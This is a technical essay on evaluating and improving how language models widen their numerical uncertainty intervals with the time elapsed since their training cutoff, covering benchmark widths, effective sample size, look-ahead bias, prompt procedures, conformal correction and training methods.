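A current assistant that is given the date most likely produces intervals that start too narrow and widen over time, more for volatile quantities than for stable ones. How closely the widening follows √h is unknown. Even with access to the data, the time-series models tended to widen their intervals too little where uncertainty grew fastest, so assistants are more likely to widen theirs too little than too much.

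## Using the benchmark as ground truth in evaluations

Evaluators can already make the missing comparison for any model, checking how fast its intervals widen against how fast they should. They don't need to know the outcomes, only the intervals the model gives for several dates and a benchmark width for each date.

An outcome shows whether an interval contained the true value, but not whether it had the right width, since one in ten correct 90% intervals doesn't contain the true value and many intervals of the wrong width do. A benchmark gives the right width directly. If the $100 price has a volatility of 0.20 and no trend, its 90% interval after fourteen months should run from $70 to $143, whether the price turns out to be $95 or $160.

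Outcomes also take time to arrive. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting predictions and waiting for the results as the ideal test, but notes that this can take months or years. Measuring growth over two years this way takes two years, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

### How little 200 outcomes can show

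Suppose a researcher asks a model for 90% intervals on 200 quantities, waits a year and counts the misses. If a recession moves many of the quantities at once, their misses come together. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the standard formula for the variance of an average of n observations when every pair has a correlation of ρ:

(s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where s² is the variance of one observation. For independent observations it would be s²/n, so the correlated ones carry as much information as

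n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Statisticians call this the effective sample size. For 200 quantities whose misses have a correlation of 0.2, it is 200/40.8, or about five. Adding more quantities hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ. The measured coverage of correct 90% intervals then has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, against 2 for 200 independent outcomes.

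A correlation of 0.2 between misses is high. An unexpected rise and an unexpected fall both count as misses, so misses correlate less than the errors behind them. If the errors are normally distributed and the 90% intervals are correct, the errors must have a correlation of about 0.56 for the misses to have a correlation of 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the misses have a correlation of about 0.06, and 200 quantities provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. Mixing rents, sporting records and exchange rates would help more than adding another hundred share prices.

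*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) applied the same kind of formula to questions about industrial maintenance, with an average of 45 questions built from each underlying rule. A model's results on questions from the same rule were correlated at about 0.9, which left an effective sample of about 130 questions. The margin of error on a score of 75% grew from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5, too wide to separate the three leading models.

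QuantSightBench is more varied. About a quarter of its 1,000 questions concern business, finance and technology, and the rest range from politics to sport. But if misses had an average correlation of 0.01, the 1,000 questions would give only as much information as about 91 independent ones. The standard error of the best model's coverage, 79.1%, would then be 4.3 points instead of 1.3. That coverage would still be clearly below 90%, but the order of the leading models would be less certain.

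Standard errors can allow for groups of related questions, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual corrections are too small when there are few groups. With only one group, nobody can calculate from the sample how much results vary between groups. For example, if all the questions in a test resolve in the same winter, the results can't show how different they would have been in another winter.

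This also creates a problem for ranking models. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who bets everything on one hidden variable, such as the winner of an election, is more likely to rank first than one who gives honest probabilities. With intervals, the hidden variable could be how turbulent the year is. In a calm year, models that give narrow intervals would score best, and a researcher who tested many models would probably pick an overconfident one. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several periods with different starting dates.

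A benchmark avoids the problem because a recession after the answers are in can't change either the model's widths or the benchmark's.

### A test that needs no outcomes

A researcher would start with quantities that follow different formulas, such as exchange rates, unemployment rates, rents and official fees. The researcher should also include constants, such as the boiling point of ethanol or a city's population at the 2021 census, for which intervals should have the same width at every date. About fifteen quantities of each kind would be enough. Before collecting any answers, the researcher should write down the benchmark width for each quantity and date, using only data from before the model's cutoff.

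The prompt should give a date as today's, as many chat services do, and ask for a 90% interval for the current value. The researcher asks each question with five dates: the cutoff, and 3, 6, 12 and 24 months later. Each date needs a separate conversation. If one conversation included both the three-month and two-year questions, the contrast might prompt the model to widen the second interval, and ordinary users don't ask these questions in pairs. With 75 quantities, five dates and two wordings, the test requires 750 short conversations.

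Recall needs its own measurement. The researcher asks for the value on the cutoff date and compares the answers with the record. The typical size of the errors, in logarithms and pooled over similar quantities, gives s₀. If a model recalls an old value and takes it for a recent one, the error counts here, and its intervals should allow for it. (A two-for-one share split halves the quoted price, so share prices need adjusting or they will produce enormous recall errors.)

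Asking about more quantities is usually better than repeating the same questions. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) measured two small OpenAI models five times on each of 100 test cases. Differences between the repeats made up less than 2% of the total squared error, and Dixon did not count repeats as extra cases. Dixon used settings that suppress randomness, so an ordinary assistant's answers would probably vary more.

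Answers also depend on how the prompt is written. In a smaller experiment with 24 cases, Dixon found that paraphrasing the prompt left the answers almost unchanged 94% of the time for one model and 100% for the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions lowered those figures to 71% and 81%. The prompts should therefore differ only in their dates, and the second wording can show how much of any change in width comes from phrasing.

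### Fitting squared width against elapsed time

For a random walk with recall error, the variance is s₀² + σ²h, which is a straight line in h. A researcher can convert each of the model's intervals, from *l* to *u*, into the variance it implies:

v = (ln(u/l)/3.29)²

A 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide (twice 1.645). The researcher plots v against h and fits a line. The intercept is the square of the recall error that the model's intervals allow for, and the slope is the square of the volatility they imply. The researcher then compares this recall error with the measured recall error, and this volatility with the benchmark.

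| Behaviour of the intervals | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Measured recall error, squared | Benchmark volatility, squared |
| All 76% of the right width | 58% of the correct figure | 58% of the correct figure |
| Elapsed time underestimated by a few months throughout | Too low, possibly negative | Correct |
| Same width at every date | Depends on that width | Zero |
| Same widening for every quantity | Can be correct | Same for a share as for a rent |

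Unlike a single coverage figure, the fitted line can distinguish general overconfidence from a date misjudged by a fixed number of months. If a model instead treats every year as six months, only the slope is too low. Underestimating the volatility has the same effect, so the line cannot separate those two errors.

In this example with invented numbers, a share stood at $100 at the cutoff, its benchmark volatility is 0.20, and the model's measured recall error for similar shares is 0.05.

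| Stated date | Model's 90% interval | Implied variance | Benchmark interval | Benchmark variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | $90 to $111 | 0.0041 | $92 to $109 | 0.0025 |
| 3 months later | $87 to $115 | 0.0072 | $83 to $120 | 0.0125 |
| 6 months later | $85 to $118 | 0.0099 | $78 to $128 | 0.0225 |
| 12 months later | $81 to $124 | 0.0168 | $71 to $140 | 0.0425 |
| 24 months later | $76 to $132 | 0.0282 | $62 to $160 | 0.0825 |

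The best-fitting line for the model's variance is 0.0041 + 0.0121h, with h in years. The square root of the intercept is 0.064, so the model's intervals allow for slightly more recall error than the model makes. The square root of the slope is 0.11, so the intervals imply a volatility of 11% a year, compared with the benchmark's 20%. The variance grows at only 30% of the benchmark's rate. If the benchmark is right, the intervals' coverage falls from 96% at the cutoff to 66% two years later.

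A cruder test plots the logarithm of the width against the logarithm of h and checks whether the slope is 0.5, as the √h rule implies. But recall error lowers this slope even when every interval is correct. At any given h, the correct slope is

½ × σ²h/(s₀² + σ²h)

The benchmark intervals for the share have a log-log slope of 0.45 when fitted to the four later dates, and the model's have a slope of 0.33. Correct intervals for a rent with a volatility of 0.04 and the same recall error have a slope of only 0.16. A researcher who looked for a slope of 0.5 would therefore rate the model's incorrect intervals for the share above the correct intervals for the rent. The slope test also can't detect intervals that are all too narrow by the same factor, because a constant factor doesn't change the slope. It can't use the answer at the cutoff either, because ln h is undefined there.

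Rounding can distort the squared-width line because language models tend to give round numbers. A correct interval for a $2,000 rent with these parameters widens from about $1,830–$2,185 after three months to $1,800–$2,220 after a year, and rounding to the nearest $50 could hide much of that change. Results for a single quantity are therefore unreliable, and the researcher should average results within each kind of quantity. The line also fits only a random walk. For other processes, the researcher should replace σ²h with the benchmark's own variance at each date. If the points curve upward, the model is behaving as if changes persist or the trend is uncertain, and if they flatten out, it is behaving as if the quantity returns to a usual level.

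### Grading a single interval

The fitted line describes a set of intervals. To grade a single one, a researcher can calculate the interval score it would get on average if the benchmark were true. Suppose the benchmark is a normal distribution, and the limits of the interval are *a* and *b* standard deviations from its centre, with *a* usually negative. The expected score, in units of the true standard deviation, is

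(b − a) + (2/α) × [φ(a) + aΦ(a)] + (2/α) × [φ(b) − b(1 − Φ(b))]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the probability below a given point. The first term is the width, and the other two are the average penalties for true values below and above the interval.

For a correct 90% interval, *a* is −1.645 and *b* is 1.645. Its width is 3.29 and its average penalty is 0.84, so it scores 4.13. If fourteen months have passed but the interval is sized for three, its limits are 0.76 standard deviations from the centre. Its width is only 1.52, but its average penalty is 5.14, so it scores 6.67.

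| Interval for the $100 price after 14 months | Expected score |
|---|---|
| $70 to $143, correct | 4.13 |
| $63 to $159, sized for 24 months | 4.53 |
| $79 to $160, right width but assuming a false trend of 10% a year | 4.75 |
| $85 to $118, sized for 3 months | 6.67 |

Unlike the fitted line, this score penalises a wrong centre.

Scoring against real outcomes would eventually give the same averages, but the scores are noisy, so it would take many outcomes. When an interval sized for three months and a correct one are scored on the same outcome, the difference between their scores averages 2.54, with a standard deviation of 6.3. It therefore takes about 25 independent outcomes for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. With an effective sample size of five, the standard error is 2.8, larger than the average difference.

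### Simulated series and known answers

For a real series, the benchmark is itself an estimate. Grob and colleagues describe the true distribution of a future inflation rate as an unobservable ground truth. In a simulation, researchers know the distribution because they choose the volatility.

Tests on simulated data can reveal failures that tests on real data miss. In *Mamba time series forecasting with uncertainty propagation* (2025), Pessoa, Campitelli and colleagues trained one neural network to forecast a series and another to predict the standard deviation of the errors. On simulated waves with added noise, the predicted spread was almost exactly right. On hourly electricity use, 93% of outcomes fell within two predicted standard deviations, close to the 95% expected. But on a simulated random walk, the networks didn't fully recover the right distribution, and the errors were largest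 at the shortest and longest horizons. Pessoa and colleagues think this is because the networks' design suits systems with an underlying predictable pattern. Electricity use follows daily and weekly cycles, so its uncertainty needn't accumulate as a random walk's does, and good coverage on that data isn't evidence that the predicted uncertainty grows correctly with time.

To test a language model in the same way, a researcher could show it sixty monthly prices of an imaginary commodity and ask for intervals 3, 14 and 24 months later. The model sees only those prices, so its ideal interval should be wider than the one calculated from the true volatility alone, to allow for uncertainty about the trend. Sixty prices give only fifty-nine changes from which to estimate the trend, so with no other information about it, the interval should be 19% wider at 24 months.

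*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) has a general solution. The researchers choose a prior, a probability distribution over possible processes, and draw the true process from it. They generate data from that process, then use the same prior to calculate what someone who saw only the data should believe. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, is correct by construction unless the code has a bug or the calculation hasn't converged. For the imaginary commodity, the prompt would have to describe the prior, because otherwise the model could reasonably start from different assumptions.

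*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trained small networks on four tasks whose posteriors can be calculated exactly, then compared the entropy of the networks' predictions with the correct entropy at every position. Each example was new, so the networks couldn't succeed by memorising answers. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the network must also infer which kind of process produced the data. Someone estimating interest rates has the same problem, because a short record may not show whether rates return to a usual level.

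Dixon used known posteriors to test ready-made language models. Each case described evidence generated by a known rule, which determined the exact probabilities of three possible states. Dixon added up the probabilities the models gave to phrases for each state and used 240 cases to learn a correction. On 100 new cases, the corrected probabilities were close to the true posteriors. Regions designed to contain the true posterior 90% of the time did so in 94% of cases for one model and 90% for the other.

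Comparison with the known posterior also showed that, before the correction, the entropy of the models' phrase probabilities had almost no correlation with the entropy of the true posterior. After the correction, the correlation was 0.74. The spread of a model's possible answers can therefore be a poor guide to how uncertain the model should be, at least until someone calibrates it. Dixon's models chose among three states rather than giving numerical limits, so the study supports the method of testing more than any conclusion about intervals.

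Dixon also found that contradictory evidence moved the probabilities in the right direction in 96% and 100% of trials, while an irrelevant sentence moved them only a little. A test of interval growth needs the same two checks, because an interval's width should change with the date but not with an irrelevant detail.

Simulated series can't test whether a model recalls a rent correctly, assumes that share prices change faster than rents, or estimates today's date accurately, so they are most useful alongside real quantities. If a model's intervals widen correctly for the imaginary commodity but not for a real share, the model can do the calculation when it has the data, and the error comes from what it recalls or assumes about the share.

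### When the model and the benchmark disagree

A benchmark can be wrong. For the interest rate discussed earlier, four plausible formulas gave 90% intervals between 7.1 and 10.6 percentage points wide after three years. A researcher should therefore use a band of widths covering all the reasonable formulas and volatility estimates, and count an interval as wrong only if its width falls outside the band. This makes the test weaker. At ten years, the band for the same rate runs from about 8 to 25 points, so few intervals would fail. The method works best over the first year or two, when the formulas differ less.

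Errors in the benchmark can also affect many quantities at once. If the researcher estimates volatility from an unusually calm decade, the benchmark will be too narrow for every share in the test, and averaging over more shares won't help. Repeating the analysis with data from a different period shows how much the result depends on the period chosen.

The model may also have information that the benchmark leaves out, such as a signed contract that fixes a price. A narrower interval could then be justified, and the researcher has to check it against outcomes. Suppose a model's 90% intervals are consistently half as wide as the benchmark's. They should contain the true value 59% of the time if the benchmark is right, and 90% of the time if the model's confidence is justified. Twenty independent outcomes are usually enough to tell these cases apart, because the standard error of the coverage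 is about 11 percentage points in the first case and 7 in the second. Five outcomes are too few, because the standard errors rise to about 22 and 13 points.

### Later data in the training text

Checking estimates against past outcomes is also difficult because the model may have seen those outcomes in training, a problem researchers call look-ahead bias. Telling a model that the year is 2015 and asking about 2017 may not solve this. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that GPT-4o could recall the exact level of the S&P 500 on some dates and the unemployment rate to a tenth of a point. They then told it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth in particular quarters was above 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after. For quarters beyond its real training cutoff, it was right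 40% of the time.

Even partial knowledge of the outcome can greatly reduce a forecast's error. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the original, so the squared error falls by a fraction w(2 − w), or 75% when the forecast moves halfway. Moving an interval's centre halfway to the truth also halves its error, so an interval half as wide as the benchmark would have the correct 90% coverage. A researcher might mistake a model that had partly remembered the answer for a well-informed forecaster.

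The usual check for such leakage compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff. This doesn't work, because models also know more about the period just before their cutoff for legitimate reasons. Zhang and Stadie show this by scoring five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the models still did significantly better on the earlier questions, which the usual check would have mistaken for leakage.

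They propose two better checks. One is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The other is to compare the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff and can't have seen the outcomes. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve models that could be used for this second check, each trained from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Asking all twelve about the same quantity in 2025 would also test the effect of real elapsed time instead of stated elapsed time. But each model has only 1.3 billion parameters, so we might learn little from their intervals about a leading assistant's.

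For new tests, the simplest precaution is to use outcomes from after the model's release. Paleka and colleagues report that GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the correct date of a mid-November meeting when the prompt claimed a November cutoff. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the release date, which is safe unless the developer later adds newer facts to the system prompt.

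Grading widths against a benchmark avoids most of this, because the grade doesn't depend on the outcome. But if a model has seen a share price from three months after its stated cutoff, it should give a narrower interval than the benchmark allows. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests for this kind of exposure on the basis that a model will give a sharp answer about a date if it has memorised later coverage of it, and should abstain if it has never seen the date. An unusually narrow interval for a date soon after the cutoff could also be a sign that the model has seen later data. The researcher can check by asking the model for the quantity month by month, much as FinDendro does, and then measure h from the last month it gets right.

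### Stated dates and blanket widening

A model may also ignore the date in the prompt. Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed that telling a model to forget what it knows can fail, but a date after the cutoff may be easier to follow because it doesn't require the model to forget anything. If the interval width still doesn't change, that is a real fault, because users who rely on the date in the prompt would get the same intervals.

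To find the cause, the researcher can ask each question in two versions. One gives only today's date, and the other adds that the last known price is, say, fourteen months old. If the interval widens only in the second version, the model isn't working out the elapsed time from the date. If it widens in neither, the model doesn't connect elapsed time with uncertainty.

A developer could also train a model to do well on the test by widening every interval for later dates. Including constants in the test would expose this, because their intervals should not widen with time. The table adds two quantities to the invented example.

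| Quantity | Benchmark volatility | Volatility implied by the model's intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Rent | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| City's population at the 2021 census | 0 | 0.09 |

Judged on the share price alone, this model seems to widen its intervals too slowly. The other rows show that it adds nearly the same uncertainty to everything, including a figure that can't change. Official fees are another useful control, because their intervals should stay flat until the next likely revision and then jump. A model that had only learned the √h rule would get them wrong.

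### Which verdicts the test supports

The benchmark doesn't have to be very accurate to reveal a large error. At a benchmark volatility of 0.20, the interval sized for fourteen months has a much better expected score than the one sized for three. The ranking reverses only if the true volatility is below about 0.14. A volatility estimated from twenty independent changes has a standard error of about 16%, or 0.03, so a true volatility that low is possible but unlikely for one share. It is much less likely for a varied set of quantities whose volatilities the researcher estimated from longer records.

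The benchmark can't reliably rank models when the differences between them are smaller. Suppose one model's intervals imply a volatility of 0.17 and another's imply 0.22. Both figures are within one standard error of the benchmark, and nobody knows the true volatility that would determine which model is better. Asking more questions would measure the widths of the models' intervals more precisely, but it wouldn't show which model is better.

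The test can therefore support a finding that a model's intervals stay the same width, narrow for later dates, widen as much for constants as for share prices, or imply less than half the benchmark volatility, but not a ranking of models that are all within about 20% of the benchmark. Simulated series allow finer comparisons, but only of how well models use data in the prompt.

Evaluators also need to keep results separate by date and by kind of quantity. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) warns that conclusions about forecasts over many steps can depend on how researchers combine the results. *TinyCast* had a calibration failure large enough to detect from outcomes alone. Its 80% intervals contained 68% of the values when pooled over 97 combinations of dataset and horizon, which looks like ordinary overconfidence. But coverage at each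 horizon implies that the intervals were about 7% too wide at short range and a third too narrow at long range. Its developers blame the practice, described earlier, of feeding back only the central forecast.

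## Ways to make intervals widen correctly

If a model's intervals widen too slowly, the easiest fix is a better prompt. The user or developer gives the model the date and has it work through the random-walk calculation before it states a range. Another option is to correct the finished answer, which also leaves the model unchanged. Training changes the model's weights, and retrieval replaces the remembered value with a newer one.

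### A procedure for the prompt

The steps below produce a 90% interval for a city's average rent. The figures are invented.

1. State today's date and the model's published cutoff: 1 December 2026 and January 2026.
2. Ask whether the answer can change over time. If it can't, set the elapsed time, trend and volatility to zero and go to step 6.
3. Ask for the latest value the model remembers and the month it refers to: $2,000, for September 2025.
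4. Count the elapsed time from that month, not from the cutoff: 15 months, or 1.25 years.
5. Ask for the usual trend and the typical unpredictable change in a year: 3% and 4%.
6. Add a recall error, preferably one measured on similar quantities: 5%.
7. Calculate the interval. The centre is 2,000 × exp(0.03 × 1.25), or $2,076. The standard deviation is √(0.05² + 0.04² × 1.25), or 0.067. The limits are 2,076 × exp(±1.645 × 0.067), or about $1,860 and $2,320.

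If the model can run code, it should do step 7 in code. Quantities that jump or return to a usual level need their own formula in that step.

Step 3 depends on the model knowing where its knowledge ends. In tests by Qian and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know figures from after its knowledge ended, while GPT-5 denied knowing many figures that it knew. A model like GPT-5 may therefore give an unnecessarily old value when asked for the last one it is sure of. Asking for its best estimate for each recent month should work better.

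The volatility in step 5 matters most for fast-moving quantities. If the model gives half the true volatility, the rent interval above is only 18% too narrow, because recall error accounts for much of its width. An interval for a share price with a volatility of 20% would be 47% too narrow. Putting a measured volatility in the prompt is safer. In *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how much disagreement European Central Bank press conferences would cause in financial markets. Its estimates were too high compared with the volatility that followed. Showing it past volatility brought them much closer but did not improve its ranking of the conferences.

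No published study appears to have tested this procedure, or any prompt that asks for the date and volatility before a numerical interval. The closest test is in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which tried 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23. Asking for the historical frequency of similar events improved the score by 0.011 to 0.014, but the gain was not statistically significant. A warning about overconfidence had no effect.

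Two prompts did significant harm. One of them, which told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, worsened the score by 0.030 and moved the average forecast from 13 to 20 percentage points away from 50%. The more formal method therefore made the models more confident and less accurate. This is a reason for caution about the procedure above, although that procedure's last step is arithmetic that a computer can do, while a model doing Bayesian reasoning has to invent a probability for each piece of evidence.

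Stating the date can also have side effects. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions unrelated to time and changed only the date in the system prompt. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates. No date was consistently better, and rewording the system prompt had about as much effect, so the date seems to act as noise. Step-by-step reasoning made one model more sensitive to the date. If interval widths are similarly noisy, a rent interval could be narrower in June than in May for no good reason. Averaging the answers for several neighbouring dates would reduce this noise.

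### Correcting finished intervals

Conformal adjustment widens intervals according to how far the correct answers to earlier questions fell outside their intervals. It gave Epstein and colleagues almost exactly the intended coverage on questions with fixed answers. For drifting quantities, the adjustment has to be calculated separately for each elapsed time.

Suppose a model gives the same interval, $85 to $118, for the $100 price with volatility of 0.20 after three months and after two years. A single adjustment based on equal numbers of three-month and two-year forecasts would widen every interval to about $70 to $144. Coverage would be 90% overall, but nearly 100% at three months and 80% at two years. Adjusting each horizon separately would leave the three-month interval unchanged and widen the two-year interval to $63 to $159.

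With *n* known answers for one elapsed time, the method ranks their distances outside the model's intervals from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

(1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

For 50 answers and a 90% target, the adjustment uses the 46th-smallest distance. The distances should be measured in logarithms. Rents and share prices need separate adjustments, but dividing each distance by the benchmark's standard deviation for that quantity and date makes the distances more comparable, so one set of answers can serve several kinds of quantity. Even under ideal conditions, the true coverage of an adjustment based on 50 answers typically differs from 90% by about four percentage points.

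The 90% guarantee requires the known answers and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the probabilities. Time series often break this condition. If volatility doubles after the adjustment is set, the interval's coverage drops from 90% to 59%.

An operator can partly avoid this by checking the model against current values. Suppose a model is eight months past its cutoff. The operator asks it for today's average rent in 50 cities that have just published the figure, then uses the errors to adjust the model's intervals for cities that haven't. Any unexpected rise in inflation will have affected both groups. The operator has to repeat this as the model ages, and it doesn't help with questions about future dates or about quantities unlike any published ones.

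Some conformal methods widen their intervals after each miss and narrow them after each hit. Cho and Matteson compared two of these, adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking, with their own GARCH correction. The table gives results for Chronos's 80% intervals for Colorado River flow, 9 to 16 steps ahead. The third column shows how far coverage typically strayed from 80% within a run of 100 forecasts.

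| Method | Overall coverage | Typical local deviation | Median width (cubic feet per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70% | 15 points | 1,952 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 80% | 21 points | 3,321 |
| Quantile tracking | 81% | 19 points | 4,295 |
| GARCH correction | 79% | 12 points | 2,185 |

Both conformal methods fixed overall coverage but made local coverage worse, and quantile tracking more than doubled the typical interval width. The conformal methods respond to whether an interval missed. The GARCH correction also uses the size of the error, so it can react faster when volatility jumps. Its advantage shrinks beyond four to eight steps because a GARCH forecast soon returns to long-run volatility.

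### Lowering confidence in facts that may have changed

When a fact is either still true or not, the equivalent of widening an interval is lowering the probability that the fact is still true. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, developed a way to do this for question-answering systems that predate current assistants. They used 322 questions whose answers can change, and 48% of the answers had changed between 2018 and 2021. Google's T5, trained on answers from 2018, scored 36% when graded against the 2018 answers and 17% when graded against the 2021 answers. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.13 to 0.26.

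Zhang and Choi trained a second model to predict how long a fact stays true. It takes in a statement such as "the last Summer Olympics were in Athens" and gives probabilities for 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. They then multiplied the original confidence, c, by the probability that the duration D is at least as long as the elapsed time:

c × P(D ≥ h)

If changes come at a constant rate λ, the probability that the remembered answer is still correct after time h is c × e^(−λh). The confidence c allows for faulty recall, as s₀ does in an interval, and λ corresponds to volatility. If a model initially assigns 90% probability to a minister's name, and ministers have a 10% chance of leaving each year, it should assign that name about 77% after eighteen months. The lost probability goes to other names, as a wider interval gives more probability to values far from the remembered one.

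This table shows the calibration error in 2021 under different adjustments. The last column is for a correction that used information about which answers had changed to set their confidence to zero.

| System | No adjustment | Same reduction for every answer | Predicted durations | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, from memory | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| DPR, searching Wikipedia from 2018 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

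For T5, using predicted durations removed nearly all of the error that ageing had added. Lowering confidence by the same amount for every answer achieved more than half of this gain, so much of it came from lower average confidence. T5's confidence also became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The test covers one three-year gap and a small set of questions, so it can't show whether confidence would fall at the right rate from year to year.

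The method also ignores how long a fact has already been true. This is harmless if changes come at a constant rate, but not if they follow a fixed schedule. Suppose an Olympic host was three years into its four-year period at the cutoff. Two years later, a model that correctly predicts a duration of four years would keep its full confidence, even though the host has changed.

GPT-4 handled the same questions more crudely, declining to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers hadn't. Declining resembles giving an infinitely wide interval, which always contains the true value but is rarely useful.

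### Training

Developers often train models on questions with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer gets the same reward whether the model is 60% or 99% sure. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that this reward measures accuracy and is not a proper score, so the trained model is likely to be overconfident. Methods such as *RL-ARC* (2026) therefore also train the model's stated confidence, using the Brier score.

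For intervals, the reward could be the interval score with its sign reversed, since that score is proper too.

The harder problem is finding suitable questions. *Position* (2026) notes that a model can't work out the right confidence by itself and needs an outside source of truth. If the questions concern dates within the training data, many of the answers are already in that data, and the model will learn to give narrow intervals. If they concern later dates, a developer who releases a model four months after its cutoff has at most four months of outcomes to train on. The model may then be used for more than a year, at elapsed times its training didn't cover. Those few months also share one set of economic conditions, so a model trained on outcomes from a calm period would learn intervals that are too narrow.

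Dhingra and colleagues' method of putting the year in front of training passages could help a model connect facts with dates, but it doesn't teach the model how wide its intervals should be. Developers could also train the model on benchmark widths, which they can calculate for any elapsed time without waiting. The model would then learn the benchmark's mistakes too, and a test based on the same benchmark wouldn't detect them.

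A model's average scores can improve with training even if it hasn't learned to judge individual cases. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to state its confidence while carrying out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, much closer to the 6% of steps that succeeded. Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare. Similarly, a model whose intervals are too narrow could improve its average interval score by widening them all equally, without learning how their width should depend on elapsed time.

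In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what such training teaches by training ten small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73 on new topics, compared with 0.04 when the untrained models stated their confidence in words.

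The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on less familiar questions they tracked consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one answer over the others. One model's predictions on medical questions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictions were far too high where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may have no internal sign of such errors, since it can favour a false answer as strongly as a true one.

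An out-of-date value is often an error of this kind. A model that learned a price of $100 in training will give that price just as consistently a year later, so an interval based only on consistency would never widen. The model may even give old values more consistently than new ones, since the training text often contains more copies of them. Yax and colleagues didn't test facts that change over time, so this is an inference from their result. To widen its interval correctly, a model has to combine what it learned in training with outside information, above all the date.

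New versions of a model raise a related difficulty. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate confidence using early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) and tested them on later ones. They focused particularly on questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another didn't. A rule such as "obscure questions get low confidence" can't succeed on these, because the model's knowledge changes while the question stays the same.

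The estimates did worse on these questions than estimates trained on the later checkpoints themselves. Training on several checkpoints at once helped, probably because it discouraged shortcuts that work for only one checkpoint. For drifting quantities, a developer could similarly train a model on the same question with several dates, so that it can't learn a single interval width for each question. Developers also need to recheck a correction fitted to one version of a model when the next version arrives.

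### Retrieving a newer value

Finding a newer value shortens the elapsed time to the age of that value, counted from the period it describes, which can be well before its publication date. In the rent example, if the model finds a reliable figure that is six months old, the standard deviation falls from 0.067 to 0.04 × √0.5, or 0.028. The interval becomes less than half as wide, mostly because the recall error disappears. For the $100 price, a quotation from three weeks ago still leaves a 90% interval of $92 to $108.

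Retrieval can also introduce a new error if the figure covers a different area or uses a different definition. That error replaces recall error in the formula.

Zhang and Choi found that newer documents alone didn't fix overconfidence. Giving DPR a 2021 copy of Wikipedia raised its accuracy from 17.1% to 19.6%, but its calibration error was still 0.37, much worse than the 0.24 it had with old documents and predicted durations. Recent models are also overconfident. Even with search, none of the models Qin and Andriushchenko tested gave 90% intervals that contained the true value at least 80% of the time.

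Predicted durations can also show when a search is worthwhile. In another test, Zhang and Choi let T5 answer from memory unless its answer had at least a 50% chance of being out of date, in which case DPR searched the newer Wikipedia. This combination answered 20.5% of questions correctly, slightly more than searching every time, while searching on only 46% of questions. For numbers, a similar rule would be to search whenever the calculated interval is too wide for the user's purpose.

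A model also has to give the new information enough weight. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested this with EvolveCast, a set of 1,613 news items matched to 203 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They asked each model for a forecast as of the question's date, then asked again with a later date and a news headline. They then compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in Metaculus's combined human forecast.

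The models' updates were often too small or inconsistent. The best model matched the direction of the human change only 35% of the time, with "no change" counted as a third direction. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best result rose to 49%. The models could therefore often identify what the news implied without adjusting their probabilities to match. The two larger models did worse when given all the news since the first date instead of only the latest item.

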